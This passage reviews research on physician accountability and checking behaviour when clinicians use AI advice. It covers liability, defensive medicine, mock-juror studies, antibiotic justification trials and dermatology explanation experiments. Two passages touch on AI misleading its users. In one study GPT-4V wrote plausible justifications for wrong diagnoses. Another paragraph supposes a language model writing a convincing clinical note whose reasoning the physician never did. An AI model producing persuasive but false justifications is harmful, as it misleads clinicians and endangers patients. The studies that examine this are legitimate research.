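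Giorgetti and colleagues worry about how oversight will work in practice, because Article 14 doesn't specify how people should exercise it. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate, fast system and asks its physicians only to approve or flag the output. Since reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon have time only to approve. They become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for errors they had no real opportunity to prevent.

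The checking model gives the same result. If the extra patients raise the burden of a check from 5 to 10, a physician with full liability stops checking (8 < 10). She is then as accountable as before but no more careful than a colleague who shares liability. Medical Economics reports a related argument from researchers who call the physician's position "no-win" because she has to rely on tools she may not fully understand while remaining fully accountable for the result. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training physicians and giving them enough time to evaluate the output, which would reduce the burden of checking or make it more effective.

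### Whom clinicians expect to answer

In the British interview study, 40 staff of one NHS trust, including AI developers and administrators, said who they thought should answer for decisions made with AI. Twenty-eight said clinicians should bear the primary responsibility, and 23 wanted the developers or the institution to share accountability. Since there were only 40 interviewees, at least 11 held both views. They evidently didn't think that holding a developer accountable has to make the physician less accountable, as an equal split of damages would.

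An administrator at the trust described a process similar to the audit in the model. Staff log every AI recommendation and whether clinicians follow or override it, and they investigate both the algorithm and its users when they see consistent errors. This might catch a physician who repeatedly accepts bad advice, but a record of acceptance doesn't show whether she checked the advice first. Clinicians were also concerned that the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents did not incorporate the AI logs. If physicians expect no one to consult the logs, they have no reason to expect a penalty from them.

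The clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* trusted AI more readily if their institution had endorsed it and it came with clear accountability structures. This gives some support to the idea that system accountability reassures physicians. It doesn't show how carefully reassured physicians check the AI's output, since a physician may trust a system enough to use it and still check every output.

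### What surveys of perceived accountability measure

Researchers have measured the perceived accountability of algorithms mostly among ordinary users. Shin (2020), in *User Perceptions of Algorithmic Decisions in the Personalized AI System*, examined how people judge the fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability of personalized AI systems, and how these judgements relate to trust. Shin and Park, in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, concluded that users treat perceived accountability as a mental shortcut when deciding whether to trust an algorithm. A physician who used this shortcut might trust a system because someone is accountable for it, without checking its recommendation.

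Surveys of clinicians have borrowed from this research without testing that possibility. *The Impact of Medical Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Nurses' Innovation Behaviour* uses four of Shin's items on explainability but none on accountability. The questionnaire in *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses' acceptance* includes three items on accountability in its 12-item score for ethical awareness. A nurse could score highly because she thinks accountability is important, even if she believes nobody is accountable for the system she uses.

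Other surveys link accountability to how risky or useful people think AI is. In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, respondents who worried more about responsibility and accountability also saw medical AI as riskier (coefficient 0.173, controlling for five other ethical concerns). If the worry causes the perceived risk, settling who is responsible would make AI seem safer, which in the checking model is a reason to check less. *Public Adoption of ADM Systems* uses a survey of 2,612 Dutch citizens to relate perceived accountability to trust, usefulness and the intention to adopt automated decision-making. But the intention to adopt a system doesn't measure how carefully a physician would use it.

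These surveys collect all their answers at one time, so they can't establish cause, and neither could the correlation among the pilots. People who already trust a system may assume that its maker is accountable, or a general liking for technology may raise both ratings. Structural equation models, which estimate several relationships together, don't solve this problem, because a model with some of its causal arrows reversed can fit the same data equally well.

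*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment that comes close to testing this question. Its 292 participants, of whom 278 were medical students and only eight were physicians, read about a fictitious system that predicts sepsis. The researchers randomly varied whether the system required a signature and whether it explained its risk score. They expected the signature requirement to lower trust, but it made no detectable difference (coefficient 0.024, P = 0.81). It did increase participants' feeling that the system threatened their professional identity (0.339, P = 0.004). Explanations increased trust (0.508, P < 0.001).

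The signature made the user accountable, so this result provides little evidence about belief in the maker's accountability. The effect of explanations may be more relevant, because showing which patient data produced a score helps make a system traceable. Traceability could therefore reassure physicians as well as help them check the system's recommendations. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because participants had no advice to verify and the researchers recorded only their opinions.

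Nobody seems to have randomly varied what physicians believe about a maker's liability and then recorded how they check its system's advice. An experiment could tell half the physicians that the maker will compensate patients for errors, and tell half of each group that the hospital will audit a random sample of cases. Researchers could plant errors in the advice and log what each physician opens and changes, to measure how much the maker's promise reduces checking and whether an audit restores it.

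## Seeking more evidence under legal and professional pressure

A physician who doubts an AI recommendation, or fears blame for following it, can reread the patient's record, order a test, refer the patient or ask a senior colleague. These are all forms of scrutiny, but they help the patient only if what the physician learns could change the treatment.

One physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) feared that an AI system would attribute chest pain to acid reflux, and that the doctor would treat the reflux and miss a heart attack. If the doctor orders an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage, an abnormal result will change the treatment. By contrast, if an AI triage tool lists a fracture as possible for a patient with a swollen but straight little toe, the doctor will tape the toe to its neighbour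 whether or not it is broken. An X-ray ordered in this case only protects the doctor from complaints about a missed fracture.

The same test can inform one patient's care but serve only to protect the physician from blame in another's. In an invented example, a blood test detects 90% of heart attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of other patients, and a physician admits anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 10%. If a patient's chance is 5%, a positive result raises it to 32%, so she admits him. If his chance is 0.1%, a positive result raises it only to 0.9%, so she should still send him home. But a physician who fears blame may find it hard to discharge anyone with an abnormal result. Testing 1,000 such low-risk patients would produce about 100 false alarms and find about one heart attack, and each false alarm can lead to more tests. Researchers who count tests can't tell the useful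 ones from the protective ones unless they ask physicians beforehand what they would do after each result.

Defensive medicine is care that serves mainly to protect the physician. It can mean doing more, such as ordering extra tests (the "positive" form), or doing less, such as referring difficult patients elsewhere (the "negative" form). According to research that Mansi and Riedl cite, worry about malpractice claims raises the cost of care but may not improve its quality. They also cite findings that physicians misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes don't alter their estimates of it. A legislature can therefore change the accountability it assigns to physicians without changing how accountable they feel.

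Physicians can practise defensively without having faced a complaint. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported defensive behaviour. It was more common among younger and less experienced psychiatrists, and earlier complaints were not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who didn't.

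### What ten physicians planned to do

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians for about an hour each. The physicians ranged from second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) to experienced clinicians. Each imagined using an AI system to help choose a drug dose at a large hospital, and saw a mock-up of the system's screen. The interviewers asked what would make them confident in the system and what mistakes they expected from the computer, themselves and other physicians. The interviewers didn't mention the law in their questions, so physicians who talked about liability had raised it themselves.

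Some of the errors they feared would come from the system's data, which might leave out what a doctor learns at the bedside, contain mistakes copied from patients' records, or fail to represent the hospital's own patients. The system might also lag behind new guidelines. All ten worried that physicians would rely on it without thinking, and one said this would be tempting when the hospital was busy.

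To decide how far to trust the system, they wanted to know who had built it and to compare it with independent clinical references such as UpToDate. They also wanted to know how to record and report its errors. One of them was unsure how a court would use a record showing that a physician had rejected the AI's advice.

Nine of the ten physicians planned to read the patient's summary first, then compare their thinking with a standard medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. Several would also consult other physicians. One said that talking to the patient's endocrinologist, or documenting a review of a specialist's notes, made them "much more comfortable prescribing the medication". The endocrinologist might know something that would change the dose, but a physician who has already settled on the dose may consult one only to have a specialist's name in the record.

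Most of the physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to additional liability. That would protect patients from bad advice but deprive them of good advice their physician had not thought of. Physicians would also not look for more evidence when a disagreement gave them good reason to.

These plans were for an imaginary case and came from ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts and then through one another. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who said they had checked because they felt responsible did not reliably check more than others, so physicians' plans may not reliably predict what they would do either.

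### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In an experiment at Imperial College London's simulation centre, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were far too high or too low. The experimenters had told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

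| Physicians' response | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted help from a senior colleague or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |

Physicians stopped or asked for help with 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Before seeing any advice, they had wanted help in 40% of cases. Requests for help rose after unsafe advice but not after safe advice, which suggests that physicians asked because they doubted the dose. Physicians who only wanted to share the blame would have had a reason to ask in every case. However, asking took no effort, since the experimenters asked each time whether physicians wanted help, and nobody had to wake a consultant at night. Junior physicians asked for help far more often than senior ones (65% compared with 25%).

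Physicians did not go back to the patient's chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had just assessed the patient and the errors were extreme. They did look more at the AI's screen. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports gaze data from 19 physicians in what appears to be the same experiment. These physicians fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, which drew little extra attention when the advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Studying the explanations more closely would have helped little, because each patient's explanations were identical whether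 the advice was safe or unsafe.

The experiment did not vary accountability, so it can't show whether accountability made physicians reject unsafe doses or ask for help. All of them may have felt accountable, because they wore eye-tracking glasses while an experimenter playing a nurse stood in the room. In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI's dose. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had meant to stop the unsafe dose but then let it through, so pressure from a colleague can also work against checking.

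### When following the AI hides its errors

Physicians can also fail to learn from evidence they already have. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments in which physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. After each decision, physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

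In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
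| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians in the first experiment followed the labels, which produced results that seemed to confirm the labels. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

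That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where about 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without the drug. The average physician treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and could have noticed that treated and untreated patients did equally well. Physicians may instead have counted the patients who recovered after treatment, which would have been about 16 in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the "less sensitive" group. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how often they gave the drug.

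Vinas and colleagues did not vary accountability either, but their results suggest one way accountability could fail. A physician who wants to be careful may follow the labels more closely and so gather even more one-sided evidence. The observations that would expose an error in the labels are also the hardest to defend. A physician who tested a label by withholding a drug from patients expected to benefit would find that decision very hard to justify if one of them died.

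The experiments leave out most of what physicians know in practice, such as a patient's history and other illnesses. The instructions did not specify whether the AI had been validated, and participants may have assumed it had. The effect is also not limited to AI or physicians, since the same researchers had earlier found it among ordinary internet users, with labels they did not describe as AI-generated.

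### How jurors judge a physician who overrules AI

Legal pressure can make physicians defer to AI if they expect more blame for overruling advice that proves right than for following advice that proves wrong. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that once an AI tool becomes part of the standard of care, ignoring it could count as negligence. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position when their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's.

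Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied how jurors might see such cases. They recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a physician treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was always harmed, so the AI was wrong whenever the physician followed its advice and right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

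In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with higher numbers meaning the decision was rated more reasonable.

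| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

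Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the effect of following the AI from the effect of giving standard care. In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 whether or not the AI had advised it. Agreement with the AI mattered more to these potential jurors than conventional treatment did. By 2023, the effect of following the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points among US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues call their results a replication, but they replicated only the pattern, not the size of the effect. Among the Germans, following the AI made a significant difference only for the standard dose with the general public and only for the high dose with physicians.

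In the game-theory model by Wei and colleagues, a physician who alone was liable lost as much by following wrong advice as by rejecting correct advice. If courts judge as these participants did, following wrong advice will cost her less even when no manufacturer shares the liability, and she will have a stronger incentive to agree with the AI. However, the ratings apply only after a patient has been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a physician who is confident that the advice is dangerous can reduce her legal risk by rejecting it, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed.

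### Missed brain bleeds and the value of a second look

The penalty for disagreeing with AI also appears in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases and randomly varied what they read about AI. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of people sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

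Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people may otherwise think of AI as "magic".

The radiologist in these cases always missed something, so the reported figures don't show how people would judge a radiologist who accepted an AI's false alarm and ordered an unnecessary scan. If people were more forgiving of that mistake, the legally safest course would be to accept every finding the AI marks, or to order another test before dismissing one.

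*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people, in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% among those who read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

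The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. The extra reading made the radiologist appear more careful but didn't change the diagnosis, so its only benefit in this case was legal. In a real clinic, reading a scan before seeing the AI's result might also help patients by giving the radiologist an independent opinion to compare with it. But it might just as easily make her defend her first opinion. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading would take longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. A hospital that adopted double reading for that reason would still need to check whether it caught more bleeds.

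Mock jurors like these read a short description and answer alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case together. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Physicians' beliefs about juries may affect their behaviour more than what juries actually do. Most physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed thought it safer to disregard an AI that disagreed with them, but the juror experiments suggest this could be a mistake. Madeira and colleagues think that worry about having to defend a decision could make psychiatrists defer to AI more, but they acknowledge that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

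### The argument that physicians face impossible expectations

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI puts "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Hospitals expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors but also hold them responsible for knowing when to override it, according to a summary of the argument in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). A physician can fail by relying on wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, and an opaque system gives her little help in telling whether the advice is correct. Patil and colleagues cite research finding that people consistently see the physician as more liable than the hospital, the AI's maker or the regulator. Patil and colleagues predict that trying to avoid both kinds of error will take extra work, contribute to burnout and perhaps cause more mistakes.

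In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe AI recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If they did the same with 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, they would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and let 17 through, but they would also stop 261 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation won't always harm the patient, since another dose may be just as good. Physicians might also stop fewer safe recommendations if unsafe ones were rarer than in the simulation. But even physicians who catch most of the unsafe recommendations may often have to explain why they overruled a system that was right.

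Nobody seems to have published a reply, but one objection is that the law requires only reasonable care from physicians. The jury experiments partly support this. Even the worst-rated decision, a high dose given against the AI's advice, averaged 3.87 among US adults in 2020, close to the middle of the scale, and 5.31 among German physicians. Participants in Bernstein's experiment were also more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Physicians may therefore hold themselves to a stricter standard than a court would.

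Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to carry more of the burden. They propose checklists for evaluating AI advice and simulation training where mistakes harm nobody. Hospitals would also record how patients fare when physicians use AI, analyse the results and share them with staff. According to Medical Economics, the three also want legal reforms to settle who is responsible when AI contributes to a bad outcome.

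The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that records of patients' outcomes could be especially useful, because a single physician who follows an AI's labels may never see enough exceptions to learn that the labels are wrong. A hospital can pool cases from many physicians, some of whom will have departed from the AI's advice, and compare the results. It would have to account for why they did so, since physicians may overrule the AI mostly for their sickest patients. It would also have to avoid punishing physicians for overruling the AI, or there would soon be too few such cases to study.

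## Whether required justifications improve decisions or only their wording

Requiring physicians to write down why they followed or overruled an AI system is a fairly mild form of accountability. Because physicians can accept advice after barely checking it and still defend it persuasively, researchers have to assess more than how well the justification is written.

### What makes a justification robust

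In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) asked 42 people what guidance clinicians need. Patients and health professionals were the largest groups. In the survey, they described accountability as a clinician's ability to fully justify the decision to use an AI. One respondent also wanted "a paper trail documenting the reasoning behind each decision". A physician could have good grounds for using a well-tested tool and still be unable to explain why its advice suits a particular patient.

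Researchers can score how robust a justification is by checking whether the physician cites findings from this patient, addresses the evidence against her decision, explains why she followed or overruled the AI, and had these reasons before she decided.

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, describe a case in which an AI tool uses biological signals to predict whether patients are ready to go home, and makes the same prediction for two of them. One lives in the city centre and has private insurance. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care when he needs it, so a wrong prediction is more dangerous for him. McCradden and Stedman think a court might expect the physician to have considered these circumstances.

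Suppose the rural patient is recovering from pneumonia and the physician sends him home. A weak note might read: "AI tool predicts low risk of readmission. Clinically stable. Fit for discharge." A strong note for the same decision might read: "Tool predicts low risk of readmission. No fever for 24 hours and normal oxygen level, consistent with low risk. But he lives two hours away and waited four days before coming in this time, and the tool does not use either fact. Discharge today, nurse to phone tomorrow morning."

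| Feature | Weak note | Strong note |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from this patient | None that would not fit most patients going home | Temperature, oxygen level, distance from the hospital |
| Evidence against the decision | None | He may come back too late if he gets worse |
| Why she followed the AI | Only that it made the prediction | It agrees with the findings, and the phone call covers what it leaves out |
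| Reasons formed before the decision | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell |

The weak note would fit the city patient equally well. Raters could test for this by reading each note without the patient's name and trying to match it to one of two records with the same AI prediction. They would also have to check the note's findings against the patient's record, since a specific reason can be false. They shouldn't know the patient's outcome, because a reasonable decision can still end badly.

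The last row of the table is the hardest to score because the software would have to save the physician's provisional decision and her reasons before showing her the AI's advice. Without that record, nobody can tell whether her stated reasons led to her decision or defend one she had already made.

### Written reasons for antibiotic prescriptions

The best field evidence on required justifications comes from a trial that involved no AI. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial covered visits for colds and similar infections, acute bronchitis and influenza, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. All the clinicians received education on the guidelines when they enrolled.

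The researchers then randomly assigned the practices to receive none, one, two or all of three interventions for 18 months. In one, which they called accountable justification, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic got a prompt to type a reason into the patient's electronic record, where colleagues could read it. In another, the software suggested treatments other than antibiotics. In the third, clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing rate with the rates of the colleagues who prescribed least.

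| Practices | Visits with an antibiotic, at the start | At month 18 | Fall beyond that in control practices, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The estimates in the last column account for some practices having more than one intervention. For accountable justification, the effect is about 70 fewer unnecessary prescriptions per 1,000 visits. This is much smaller than the 18-point fall in those practices because prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices. A hospital that introduced a similar prompt without a control group could easily credit it with more than twice its real effect.

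Much of the benefit disappeared after the prompts ended. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) examined prescribing 12 months after the trial. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the inappropriate prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been required to justify their prescriptions and fell from 14% to 12% in control clinics, narrowing the gap from 7.9 percentage points to 1.8. The starting figures differ slightly from those the trial itself reported for month 18. The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with the rate rising from 4.8% to 6.3%.

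Clinicians who had learned to judge these infections better would presumably have continued to do so, which suggests that those who relapsed had mainly been reacting to the prospect of having to write a justification. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the emails, by contrast, may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. The researchers also cautioned that the clinicians were volunteers and were followed for only a year, and advised institutions to consider using such interventions long term.

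### Why antibiotics were an easy case

The right decision was known in this trial, which counted only visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics and excluded patients with other illnesses or infections that might have justified them. The protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, assumes that clinicians know the guidelines well, so the prompt only had to get them to act on what they already knew. A physician who reads an AI's diagnosis often doesn't know whether it is right, and having to write a reason won't help her find out.

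Clinicians could also easily avoid writing a reason by withholding the antibiotic, which was what the researchers wanted. The trial could therefore succeed even if every reason clinicians typed was poor. Its main outcome was the prescribing rate, which does not measure the quality of the reasons.

Clinicians could also have avoided the justification requirement by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. A smaller pilot trial of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, provides some evidence against this. Prescribing for all respiratory infections combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2% of visits, so clinicians weren't merely moving prescriptions from one diagnosis to another. But the pilot found no significant relationship between required justifications and prescribing for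 the infections that don't need antibiotics. The rate for those infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, which left little room to detect the effect of any one intervention.

A 2026 review of randomised trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital ones. This supports holding clinicians accountable in some form, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing a reason, since feedback alone may explain much of the difference.

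When physicians use an AI system, the choice that takes less effort depends on when the software asks for a reason. If it asks only when they overrule the AI, agreeing is easier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a physician would normally overrule 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. If having to write a reason makes her drop a third of each kind of override, she will overrule 40 wrong recommendations and 60 correct ones. She will then follow 60 wrong recommendations instead of 40, although her total number of mistakes will fall from 130 to 120, which makes the requirement look successful. The antibiotic trial had no such trade-off, because clinicians dropped only prescriptions they shouldn't have written.

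### Rare prompts and frequent ones

Prompts in the antibiotic trial were also rare enough that clinicians could write a thoughtful justification each time. The 248 clinicians had 16,959 relevant visits during the intervention period, or fewer than four each per month. If they wanted to prescribe an antibiotic at 23% of those visits, as they had at the start, each would have had to justify a prescription less than once a month on average. Patients excluded from the analysis may have added some prompts.

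Prescribing software shows physicians alerts about allergies, doses and possible drug interactions, and often prompts them for a reason when they override one. A physician who overrides ten alerts a day gives about as many reasons daily as a clinician in the antibiotic trial would have given in a year. She can leave the box empty if the software lets her, choose "benefit outweighs risk" from a menu, or type "will monitor" and never order the blood test. An administrator can count the empty boxes and stock phrases in the log, but someone has to open the patient's record to find out that she never ordered the test.

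A physician may have a good reason to dismiss a drug interaction warning with a stock phrase, for example when the patient has taken both drugs together for years. But after many such warnings, she may enter the same phrase for the one patient who is at risk, and an audit that only counted completed boxes would not reveal the mistake.

AI advice could trigger requests for reasons rarely or often. An AI that flags an occasional dangerous dose would trigger them rarely, like the antibiotic prompt, while one that suggests a category for every mammogram would require dozens of reasons a day. Requests would also stay rare if physicians had to give reasons only for a random sample of cases, including agreements as well as overrides, as suggested earlier for reviews, provided they knew which cases were in the sample before deciding them.

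### Reasons that come from the AI

Many AI systems now supply an explanation with their advice, and a physician who must justify a decision can repeat it. Suppose a system labels a mole as melanoma and adds that its border is irregular, and the physician writes "irregular border, suspicious for melanoma" in the record. The note cites a finding from this patient and appears to explain why she agreed, but she may have taken both the diagnosis and the finding from the system. If the system is wrong, its explanation will usually support the same error.

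McCradden and Stedman think such explanations are a poor basis for a decision. Heatmaps, for example, can mark irrelevant areas along with relevant ones, and the same heatmap can accompany very different clinical facts. Physicians find a heatmap convincing when it marks the area they would have looked at, and assume that the system reasoned as they would have. Like Giorgetti and colleagues, McCradden and Stedman worry that an explanation may not show how the system reached its output.

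One commentary compares AI systems to drugs. A physician can prescribe a drug responsibly without knowing how it works, provided she knows the evidence that it works and the kinds of patients researchers tested it on. When ChatGPT suggests a diagnosis, the commentary advises physicians to ask whether a colleague in the same position would find their decision reasonable without that suggestion. It also advises them to document their reasons thoroughly. It does not test whether physicians who follow this advice make better decisions.

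The advice may also be getting harder to enforce. A language model with access to the patient's record could write the strong discharge note above, including the long journey and the four-day delay, for a physician who had considered neither. Raters would give the note full marks on the first three features. They could tell that the reasoning wasn't hers only by comparing the note with the provisional reasons she recorded before seeing the AI's recommendation.

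### Explanations of skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the effects of AI explanations, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. It is the preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published article.

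Lay people judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence level alone, or with a heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images, wrote the explanations to justify whatever the first model had predicted.

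| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and hurt the most when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the changes in the table held for a less accurate AI, lay people would do better with the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

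A wrong answer can come with plausible reasons. After a model labelled a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V explained the label by writing that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented features and more often referred to ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Someone who checked a note based on such an explanation against the image might well accept it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, for MIT News, that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, so how convincing they found an explanation was a poor guide to whether its reasons were good.

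The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.27). Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them.

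Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them. That may be true, but the physicians initially diagnosed only one case in nine correctly, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A physician who has already misdiagnosed a rash can switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing her score. Lay people started at 69.7% accuracy, so theirs could fall much further.

The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. The researchers called participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 such cases. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had about a 74% chance of getting none of them right and being counted as deferential. Medical students were more likely than physicians to meet this definition, but they may have trusted the AI more or only known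 less dermatology.

Lead author Orson Xu told MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her own training. But the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong, and the experiment didn't record how they reasoned. Physicians who saw written explanations had a better sense of when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This would be useful in a justification, since a physician who knows she is unsure can say so and arrange a follow-up.

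When participants see the AI's answer may matter too. Half saw it before giving their own. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations made physicians in that condition particularly deferential. In the preprint, explanations raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points. However, each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, claims only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

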